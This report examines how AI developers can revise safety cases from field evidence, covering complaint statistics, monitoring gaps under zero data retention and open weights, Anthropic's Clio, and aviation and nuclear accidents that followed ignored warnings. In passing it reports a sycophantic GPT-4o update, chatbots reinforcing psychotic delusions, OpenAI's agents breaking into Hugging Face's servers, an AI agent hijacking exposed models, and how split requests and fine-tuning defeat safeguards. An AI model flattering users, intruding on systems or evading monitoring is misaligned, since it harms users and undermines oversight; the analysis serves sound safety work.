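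OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests of long conversations but gave no new estimate of how common crises were. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public benchmark, released in September, that extends testing from emergencies to everyday problems. The benchmark contains 1,215 invented conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, and its mix of topics does not match their real frequency in ChatGPT. It can help compare models but not update the 2025 percentages.

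Outside tests suggest that models have improved. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. It found that responses to obvious crises had become much better, but that models still had trouble with less clear ones, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 responses would still have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one failure, down from 95 per cent.

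Hospital records provide a count of cases that does not depend on the developer. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that identified 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms had worsened through contact with a chatbot. They made up 0.013 per cent of the centre's psychiatric patients. In 18 cases the chatbot reinforced existing distorted ideas, and in three it seemed to trigger symptoms in a previously healthy person. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 61 per cent of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, and that this group may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs.

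This percentage is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, because it describes psychiatric patients rather than ChatGPT users in a week. The hospital count is probably too low, since it includes only patients whose doctors recorded their AI use. About 86 per cent of the recorded interactions came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This could be because the model was more sycophantic, more people were using chatbots, or doctors had started asking about them.

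OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, found that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average hides the few heavy users who may be most at risk. Judging the reminders requires a comparison with similar teenagers who saw none, because many of those who stopped would have done so anyway. The campaign group Common Sense Media tested the service's warnings to parents about suicide or self-harm and reported that they often came late or never. OpenAI disputes the test, arguing that many of the accounts had not finished activating parental controls.

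### Using complaints to revise a safety case

Complaints are most useful for finding hazards that a safety case omits. One credible complaint can be enough to show that a kind of harm is possible, and the developer can then look for it. A developer that claims to have listed every serious hazard can also search public incident databases for cases that fit nothing on its list, including cases involving other companies' products.

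User complaints are poor evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers, but verified complaints set a minimum for the rate. Suppose the example model has given three billion answers, and reviewers confirm that 3,500 different answers reported by users were harmful. That exceeds the model's limit of one per million, however many other cases went unreported. If reviewers confirm only 50, the developer has learned almost nothing about whether the model is within its limit.

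A fall in complaints is evidence of greater safety only if people were as likely to report harm as before. Suppose a product harms 1,000 people in one year and 6 per cent complain, then harms 2,000 the next year and 2 per cent complain. Complaints fall from 60 to 40 while the harm doubles. A formal rate test on the complaints cannot separate a change in harm from a change in reporting.

A developer can check whether users' reporting has changed by comparing complaints about faults that affected a known number of users. If a bug cuts off answers for 100,000 users in March and 500 complain, but only 150 complain about a similar bug in September, users have probably become less willing to report. The developer should then distrust a fall in other complaints over the same period.

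A developer can also randomly assign users to one of two versions of a model in the same week. News coverage will affect both groups about equally, so a difference in complaints is more likely to come from the models. But this comparison would still favour a flattering model, as OpenAI's A/B test did, so people other than the users need to read a sample of the conversations.

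## Use that the developer cannot see

An *observability gap* is use of a system that its developer cannot see, so that harm there produces no signal. The example developer hosts its model and could in principle inspect all the traffic. In practice, developers review only part of their traffic, promise some customers not to keep their data, let other companies run their models, and sometimes publish the parameters for anyone to download. From the least to the most severe, the gaps are:

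| How people use the model | What the developer can still see | Claims that lose field evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service, with sampled or late review | Some conversations, perhaps weeks later | Detection |
| Through business accounts whose data the developer does not keep | Automatic verdicts on separate requests | Detection, rate, and safeguard for tasks split into pieces |
| Inside applications that other companies build | Requests and answers, but not their effects | Capability and rate; response in part |
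| Inside a customer's or cloud provider's systems | Whatever the customer or provider passes on | Capability, safeguard, rate and detection; response in part |
| As open-weight copies | What outsiders publish | All five |

### Gaps in hosted and licensed use

Sampling weakens the safety argument least. A random sample can still support the rate claim, but it provides little support for the detection claim because it would usually miss a group as small as the fraud group.

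Evidence can also expire before a late review. OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for no more than 30 days. Under the same rule, by the time the bank called, the example developer would have lost the logs from the first 12 days of the fraud group's six weeks of activity. If the group sent requests at a steady pace, those logs would have covered about 3,400 of its 12,000 requests, including the ones most likely to show how long it took to find its method.

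Some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for these accounts judge each interaction separately, so they could easily miss a task split into harmless-looking pieces. Reviewers also cannot read the flagged answers, so the rate claim depends on classifier flags that are mostly false alarms.

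In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers to accept 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, a pattern visible only across many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

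OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. Anthropic then announced its own system, in which customers can store the logs themselves and have their own staff review the alerts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promises eligible customers zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until that system is ready. Until then, by Anthropic's own argument for retention, Anthropic could miss misuse spread over many sessions at those customers.

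OpenAI's design is better suited to revising a safety case because OpenAI can at least count the alerts of each type, though its staff cannot confirm them unless the customer shares the conversations. An alert that only the customer receives does not help if the customer is misusing the model.

Harm can also occur outside the conversation, in an application that another company has built on the model. Suppose a company sells a tool that uses the example model to write and run maintenance scripts. A script that deletes old accounts is routine on the user's own network but an attack on someone else's. The developer sees the same text in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the answer was harmful or whether the answer helped a novice do something they could not have done alone. The developer may also have to cut off thousands of innocent users to stop one attacker.

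Sometimes another company holds the logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider processes the data on Amazon Bedrock and for one version of Claude on Google Cloud. When a customer runs a model on its own computers, the developer learns only what the customer passes on, and the customer may know little. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A developer can end a customer's contract, but that may not stop an intruder who is already using the customer's copy.

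### The arithmetic of silence

If each harm has a 1 per cent chance of being reported to the developer, independently of the others, the chance that 100 harms produce no report is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For *n* harms and a reporting chance of *r*, it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A developer that receives no reports can be 95 per cent confident only that there were fewer than about 3/*r* harms, by the rule of three, or about 300 if *r* is 1 per cent.

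A lack of reports is even less informative when reports are not independent. Suppose the 1 per cent reporting rate is an average, with one customer in 100 reporting every harm and the others reporting none. If all 100 harms happen at one randomly chosen customer, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be reported.

An absence of reports is evidence of safety only if harm would probably have led to reports. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a safety claim is false, and expects 100 serious harms a year if it is false and five if it is true. If each harm has a 1 per cent chance of being reported, a year without reports lowers the developer's estimate from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. If that chance is one in 10,000, the estimate stays at almost exactly 20 per cent.

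A developer should therefore estimate how likely incidents are to be reported before it cites a year with few reports in a safety case. It could arrange harmless test incidents at business customers, with their managers' consent, and count how many the staff report. Three reports from 30 tests would suggest that about 10 per cent of incidents are reported, although the true figure could be from 2 to 27 per cent. Real misuse may also be harder to notice than a test. The developer of an open-weight model cannot run this check across its users, because it does not know who most of them are.

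### Open-weight models

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that update with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters and more than three million downloads a month. If someone found an equally serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people could keep using the existing copies. OpenAI would also have no usage logs to show how many people the fault had affected.

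Most of the example argument would fail if the developer published its model. The response claim would be false, because the developer cannot suspend access to a copy on someone else's computer. The developer could find misuse within days only by luck, and it would have neither a count of harmful answers nor a denominator for the rate claim.

The safeguard claim would fail too, because users can remove a model's refusals with a short round of further training, called *fine-tuning*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a novice doesn't need the skill to do this, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Only the capability claim could still support the conclusion, and the developer would have to test it on the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced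 group could make.

When developers cannot see how their models are used, evidence of misuse comes mainly from outsiders. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying models that people ran with a tool called Ollama on internet-accessible computers. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that the companies found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safeguards. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity.

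If the hidden prompts were similar to the visible ones, the overall share of harmful prompts would also be 7.5 per cent, but the figures alone are consistent with anything from about 2 to 77 per cent. A harmful prompt also doesn't prove that anyone came to harm. And a careful criminal would not leave a model exposed to the internet, so the study could have missed the users who matter most to a safety case.

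Counts of altered models have similar limits. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform, which distributes AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one offered for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count is strong evidence that people can remove safeguards and share the results, but we can infer little from it about how many people use the altered models or for what.

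Even when investigators find misuse, they may not be able to tell which model was involved. Developers can hide an identifying signal, or *watermark*, in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the parameters less precisely. Researchers can also compare two models' parameters to see whether one descends from the other. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions. If nobody can identify the model behind an incident, the model's developer won't know that its safety case needs reopening.

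A developer that finds a false claim in its safety case can revise the case for its next release, but it cannot recall the model it has already released. It should still publicly withdraw the safety case's conclusion, because companies that built products on the model need to know, as do people who can defend against its misuse, such as email providers. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend shifting the response from the developer to the wider ecosystem if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

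### Faults that outsiders find

Supporters of open release reply that it lets many more people look for a model's faults. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter making this argument, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model with the same tools an attacker would have, study its internal workings and check its developer's claims. The release of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

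Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Even after someone finds a fault in an open-weight model, people who run copies choose whether to install a correction, and an attacker will keep the faulty version. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, even though this misuse is well known. Outsiders also cannot see private use. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover biological misuse of Claude partly because it runs the model itself.

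The reply is therefore strongest for faults that anyone can find by testing the model. Outside tests can provide better evidence about the capability and safeguard claims than a developer's own tests, especially when the developer publishes few. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only gpt-oss came with a report on how the model behaved after deliberate tampering. Some other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Outside tests cannot, however, replace usage logs as evidence of how often people misuse a model.

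### Clio and its successor

Anthropic's Clio finds patterns in conversations without anyone having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude summarises some feature of each conversation, such as the user's task, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, along with any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

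When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and can trace a group back to its accounts. It found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Clio also exposed weaknesses in the company's classifiers, which had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

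Clio is less suited to finding rare misuse. A random sample of a million of the example model's requests would include only about four from the fraud group. Analysts can improve their chances by first selecting a risky kind of conversation, as Anthropic did when Claude became able to operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues caution that even then, Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It also leaves out some customers with zero data retention and cannot show what people did after a conversation.

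Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot that opened it to teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations, chose its own questions and was free to publish unflattering results. But the teams never saw the conversations themselves, so they could not easily tell when a badly worded question had produced misleading categories. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong.

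Anthropic also withheld categories that described how users got around its safeguards. Withholding them from public data is sensible, but anyone reviewing a safeguard claim would need those categories and should have confidential access.

Better privacy can make such tools less informative. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. This will protect users better but hide more small groups from outside researchers.

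### Reporting duties and wider margins

A developer that cannot see the data can write reporting duties into its customer contracts. If this raised the chance of each harm being reported from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of receiving no reports from 100 harms would fall from 37 per cent to about one in 38,000. The contract should require customers to regularly report the number of confirmed cases, even when it is zero, and describe how they looked for them. Otherwise the developer cannot distinguish a customer that found nothing from one that never looked. A customer that fears losing access will still have a reason to under-report.

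*Third-party flaw reporting* lets people who are neither the developer nor its customers report a fault. For a hosted model, one reporting address may be enough. For an open-weight model, the report should also go to platforms that host altered copies and to companies that have built on the model, because those copies and products may have the same fault. These channels can be hard to find. Newsmax reports that when Reuters asked Meta how people might report misuse of its open models, a spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's protection tools and guide to responsible use.

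Developers can also share incidents. Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open-weight model watch for abuse of comparable hosted models and assume that its own model may be abused in similar ways. This is a good way to discover kinds of misuse, but the hosted model's figures could greatly understate how common they are with the open model, because attackers whom the hosted model refuses may switch to the open one.

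None of these measures can recall a published model, so its developer needs a wider safety margin before release. Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They leave the size of the margin to an overall judgement of the model, its potential users and society's ability to cope with misuse. They also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But users can still give the model the missing information.

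A developer may object that it doesn't need a wide margin because similar models are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) partly supports this with an example. On a test of practical biological knowledge that could be misused, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. One more such release might add little danger. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases accumulate. If ten successive releases each raised the danger by 5 per cent, the total increase would be 63 per cent.

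Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered the model through an interface, and published the parameters only after completing its safety evaluations. The hosted stage is the developer's last chance to collect usage logs that cover every user. The developer should decide beforehand which findings would stop publication, because once the parameters are public, it can apply those findings only to the next release.

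## Accidents that repeated after an earlier warning

A developer that learns of a failure may leave its safety case unchanged. Aviation and nuclear power have a longer record of this than AI, and official inquiries have examined several accidents in those industries that closely resembled an earlier event. In four of them, people in the industry knew about the earlier event weeks, months or years before the accident. Only one, the loss of the Nimrod, involved a formal safety case. In the other three, the accepted safety argument was spread across rules, designs and training, but the earlier event still contradicted some of its claims.

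### A misunderstood clearance at Dulles

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit Mount Weather in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the mistake to the words "cleared for the approach". The controller gave TWA's crew this clearance when the aircraft was 44 miles from the airport and set no minimum altitude. The crew believed a controller would not clear them until they were past all obstacles, so they descended directly to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet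 on his chart but decided it did not apply to his route. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart and keep clear of the ground themselves.

The accepted argument therefore depended on the claim that pilots and controllers agreed about who was responsible for avoiding the ground. The United crew's descent was good evidence against that claim. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew realised their mistake after landing and reported it through an anonymous scheme that United had started that January. United contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. United's representative believed afterwards that controllers would issue the clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flight on radar when they had time.

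The airline also asked several of its pilots to interpret the chart, and all of them did so correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA, and sent a reminder to its own crews. Asking a few pilots was a weak test, because even if one pilot in 20 would misread the chart, five pilots would all read it correctly 77 per cent of the time. The pilots also knew they were being asked about the chart, whereas TWA's crew had to interpret it in turbulence while planning a landing at an airport they had not expected to use.

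The US Air Force and TWA had also warned the FAA that pilots might take the clearance as permission to descend without restriction. FAA witnesses testified after the crash that they had been unaware of any possible misunderstanding, but the NTSB found that the agency had known of the problem for several years. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with United's information. This fits the NTSB's finding that the FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports.

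Two of the NTSB's five members disagreed with the majority about the cause. They argued that the wording was clear enough, and that an existing rule required the controller to give an altitude limit. In their view, the captain should also have followed the minimum on his chart or asked for clarification. Another airline's pilot had asked about a similar clearance half an hour before the crash and landed safely. If the dissenters were right, the near miss called for better training rather than new procedures. But they also noted that other controllers said they would have handled the flight much the same way. When several controllers and two crews make compatible mistakes, the procedure is probably at fault, even if a careful reader could have understood it.

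The FAA changed the procedure so that controllers had to give altitude limits. It also ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and began adding an altitude alarm to controllers' radar. These changes addressed the hazard that had killed TWA's passengers, but the FAA still needed a way to learn about other hazards.

### Confidential reporting

In May 1975 the FAA started a reporting programme and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Pilots were wary because the agency collecting reports of their mistakes could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over, as programme director Reynard recounts in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

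A pilot, controller, mechanic or other witness sends in a report, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They may call the reporter to ask why something happened. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it. In 2023, for example, the Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking after an alert about a confusing taxiway.

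People who report to ASRS receive two kinds of protection. Under *use immunity*, the FAA cannot use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. *Transactional immunity* spares that person a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. It applies only if the person reported the violation within ten days and it was their first in five years, was unintentional, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. Reynard considers use immunity essential, but thinks that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity. The FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979, and Reynard argues that the original, more lenient version would eventually have caused the programme to fail. Neither kind of immunity covers criminal acts or accidents, and ASRS passes reports of them to the authorities.

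Each reporter gets a receipt, a letter of thanks and the latest safety newsletter within days. The letters may encourage people to keep reporting, since those who never hear what happened to a report are less likely to send another.

In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of those alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts (NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026)). The rate has fallen from about one alert per 11 reports in the first quarter to one per 280 over the program's history. This could be because most reports now describe familiar problems, because pilots report smaller problems to obtain immunity, or because screeners miss more, but the totals alone don't show which.

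NASA acknowledges that ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself. An FAA and NASA evaluation found that its alerts needed improvement, but *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* points out that the promises of confidentiality and immunity limit what reformers can change. For instance, once ASRS has removed a reporter's name, nobody can ask the reporter whether a repair solved the problem.

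### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was cooled by water under high pressure. A relief valve on a tank called the pressurizer opened if the pressure rose too far. If the valve then stuck open, the reactor would lose water, and emergency pumps would start to replace it. But during a leak there, the water level in the pressurizer could rise while the pressure fell, because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank. Operators who relied on the level might conclude that the reactor had too much water and turn the pumps down.

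In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shut off the emergency pumps during a leak. Little harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The near miss contradicted a central claim of the plant's design, that operators would let the pumps run.

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which had built both reactors, and the NRC both investigated the event. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither told other plants what their operators should do. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior B&W engineer urged the company to send operators more precise instructions, but his warning "fell between the cracks". In April 1978 an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent B&W a report raising a similar concern. B&W took nine months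 to answer and never told its other customers. Relief valves had also stuck open at B&W plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not told customers about those failures either.

B&W therefore had an actual event, a warning from its own engineer and a similar concern from outside the company. Together these were far stronger evidence than any one alone, but it seems to have been nobody's job to combine them.

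At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same valve had stuck a year earlier. Managers installed an indicator light afterward, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. A hot pipe below the valve would normally suggest a leak, and plant rules required the operators to close the backup valve if the pipe exceeded 130°F. But the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks, so the operators had become used to it, much as NASA's engineers became used to O-ring damage before Challenger.

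The Commission judged that the B&W engineer's warning could have prevented the accident if people had heeded it, but sending it out might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear training, and nobody had taught them what to look for. A summary sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the member of the training department who received it often took several more to read it, so a warning sent 13 months before the accident could easily have still been unread when the accident happened. Operators had one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants.

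The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that the rules for the plant's quality checks covered only equipment classed as "safety-related", which left out the relief valve. A safety case will have the same gap if it omits a component because its writers assume the component doesn't matter.

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect reports from all their plants. INPO's staff screen the reports, send every plant lessons and recommended actions from serious events, and visit plants to check whether managers have carried them out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its own office to analyse operating experience and began its programme for studying accident precursors. These arrangements fixed the gaps in handling warnings that preceded the accident, but people can still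 fail to act on a warning they have received. In 2001 the NRC asked plants to inspect reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year, then let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid there, they found that acid had eaten a large hole in it.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the claim that pilots would recognise and correct a mistaken activation within seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012. Boeing nevertheless left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

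On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew worked out how to switch off the electric motor that was tilting the tail. They completed the flight but left the most alarming symptoms out of the maintenance log. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air 610, and it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

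This time the warning spread quickly. Within ten days Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin, and the FAA had ordered them to tell pilots how to recognise and stop the motion. Boeing began to redesign the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a redesign, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming some 4,800 aircraft and about 45 years. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the redesign. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

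Most of the crashes in the FAA's estimate were expected decades later, so it was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds. Fewer than 400 of the eventual 4,800 aircraft were flying that winter. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft flying, the FAA's figures implied a roughly 1 per cent chance that one would crash in the three months before Ethiopian 302. The FAA could reasonably have thought a short delay was tolerable, particularly as crews now had instructions.

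The estimate, however, depended on the assumption that 99 in 100 of those crews would respond correctly. Two crews had met the fault by then. One lost the aircraft, and the other had help from an extra pilot. If crews failed only one time in 100, the chance that at least one of the first two would fail was 2 per cent. Neither crew had received the new instructions, so their record was not a fair test of crews who had, but it was enough to show that the 99 per cent figure needed evidence. If crews actually failed half the time, the risk over those three months was 50 times the FAA's figure, or tens of per cent.

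The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They appear to have switched the motor back on, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. The FAA's interim measure had relied on the claim that pilots could cope, which the first crash had already called into question. A better measure, such as disabling MCAS or grounding the aircraft, would not have depended on that claim.

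Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The plane returned to service in the United States 20 months later, with software that compares readings from both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS to the FAA and tightens the review of assumptions about how pilots will respond.

### The Nimrod's safety case

Unlike the other operators, the Nimrod's operators had a formal safety case written to find such dangers. It was finished shortly before Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard.

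The fire needed fuel and a source of heat in the same place, and there had been warnings about both. Nimrods had leaked fuel for years, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and damaged the structure around it. The crew landed safely. The safety case rested on the claim that fuel and hot pipes were unlikely to combine to start a fire, and the leaks and the burst duct were good reasons to re-examine it. Engineers treated the leaks mainly as a maintenance problem and the burst as a fault in a duct. Neither led anyone to re-examine the whole argument.

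Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that people had approached the safety case assuming the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. But by the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire rules out only rates above about one every ten years across the whole fleet, at 95 per cent confidence. The pipes and seals were also ageing, so the early years were weak evidence about the later ones.

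The inquiry also found that BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Under Bloomfield and colleagues' strict rule, these unresolved doubts meant that its conclusion would have counted as unsupported from the start. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft and the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, accepted the safety case anyway.

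In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently of the people who run the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and renamed "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of collecting evidence that there were none.

### Where each warning stopped

| Accident | Claim already in doubt | Who knew | Why the argument stood |
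|---|---|---|---|
| TWA 514 | Pilots and controllers agree who avoids the ground | One airline, staff at Dulles tower; the FAA, in general terms | Unshared, and the FAA did not respond to the wider concern |
| Three Mile Island | Operators will keep emergency water flowing during a leak | The manufacturer and the regulator | Unshared, although at least one engineer understood it |
| Ethiopian 302 | Pilots will quickly correct a false activation | The manufacturer, the regulator and airlines | Understood but outweighed, on an optimistic estimate |
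| Nimrod XV230 | Fuel and hot pipes are unlikely to start a fire together | Engineers and the team responsible for the aircraft | Misread as separate maintenance faults |

In each of these cases, the people concerned had already received enough warning to justify a review, although more reports might have helped. Sharing the warnings more widely would have helped most at Dulles and Three Mile Island, but it would have done little for the MAX, because every airline that flew the aircraft already knew about the first crash.

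All of these cases ended in a second accident, so they cannot show how often organisations ignore warnings. When an airline acts on a near miss, there is usually no crash and no public inquiry. Hindsight also makes the crucial warning look clearer than it was, as Vaughan argued about Challenger. Even allowing for hindsight, Davis-Besse and the first MAX crash were hard to dismiss as noise, because people had already identified the mechanism that would cause the second accident.

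### The complete feedback loop

Working systems take each warning through five steps:

1. *Report.* Someone who saw the event describes it, without having to fear that honesty will cost them their job.
2. *Screening.* People who know the system pick out the serious reports and group related ones.
3. *Investigation.* Someone with access to the evidence finds out why the event happened and which accepted claim it contradicts.
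4. *Binding action.* Someone with authority orders a change and sets a deadline.
5. *Check.* Someone other than the person who made the change tests whether it worked.

A warning gets through only if all five steps in the chain succeed. If each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, about 59 per cent of warnings get through. If the last step succeeds only 20 per cent of the time and the others stay at 90 per cent, that falls to 13 per cent, and better reporting cannot raise it above 20 per cent.

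United's crew completed the first step by filing a report, and the airline screened and investigated it well enough to warn its own pilots. The next step, binding action, failed because the airline could not change the FAA's procedures and did not ask the FAA to do so. Reports about Davis-Besse led to investigation but not to action. The Nimrod's leaks and burst duct led to repairs, but nobody investigated the claim that both bore on. After Lion Air 610, the first four steps took less than two weeks, but nobody checked whether ordinary crews could carry out the instructions in a cockpit full of alarms. The FAA could have arranged that check in a simulator.

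In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports through ASRS, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA issues orders. This division protects reporters from punishment and investigators from pressure to defend past decisions. Congress requires the NTSB to be independent, and the board can criticise the FAA freely, as it did over TWA 514. The drawback of this independence is that the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, including the 14 it made after that crash, so it has to campaign for them. INPO combines more of these steps in one body, and its visits to plants provide the check that ASRS lacks. But INPO belongs to the nuclear industry, which it inspects, and it keeps most of its findings confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

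### How far the comparison extends to AI

Airlines learn from each other's near misses because they fly much the same aircraft on the same routes for decades. Everyone who uses a hosted AI model shares one set of parameters, so in that respect they are like airlines flying identical aircraft. But customers combine the model with their own instructions and tools, and the developer may replace it within months. B&W took nine months to answer the Tennessee Valley Authority. An AI developer that took as long might already have retired the model in question. The lesson would still matter if the next model's safety case included the same claim, which is a good reason to file incidents by the claim they contradict as well as by model.

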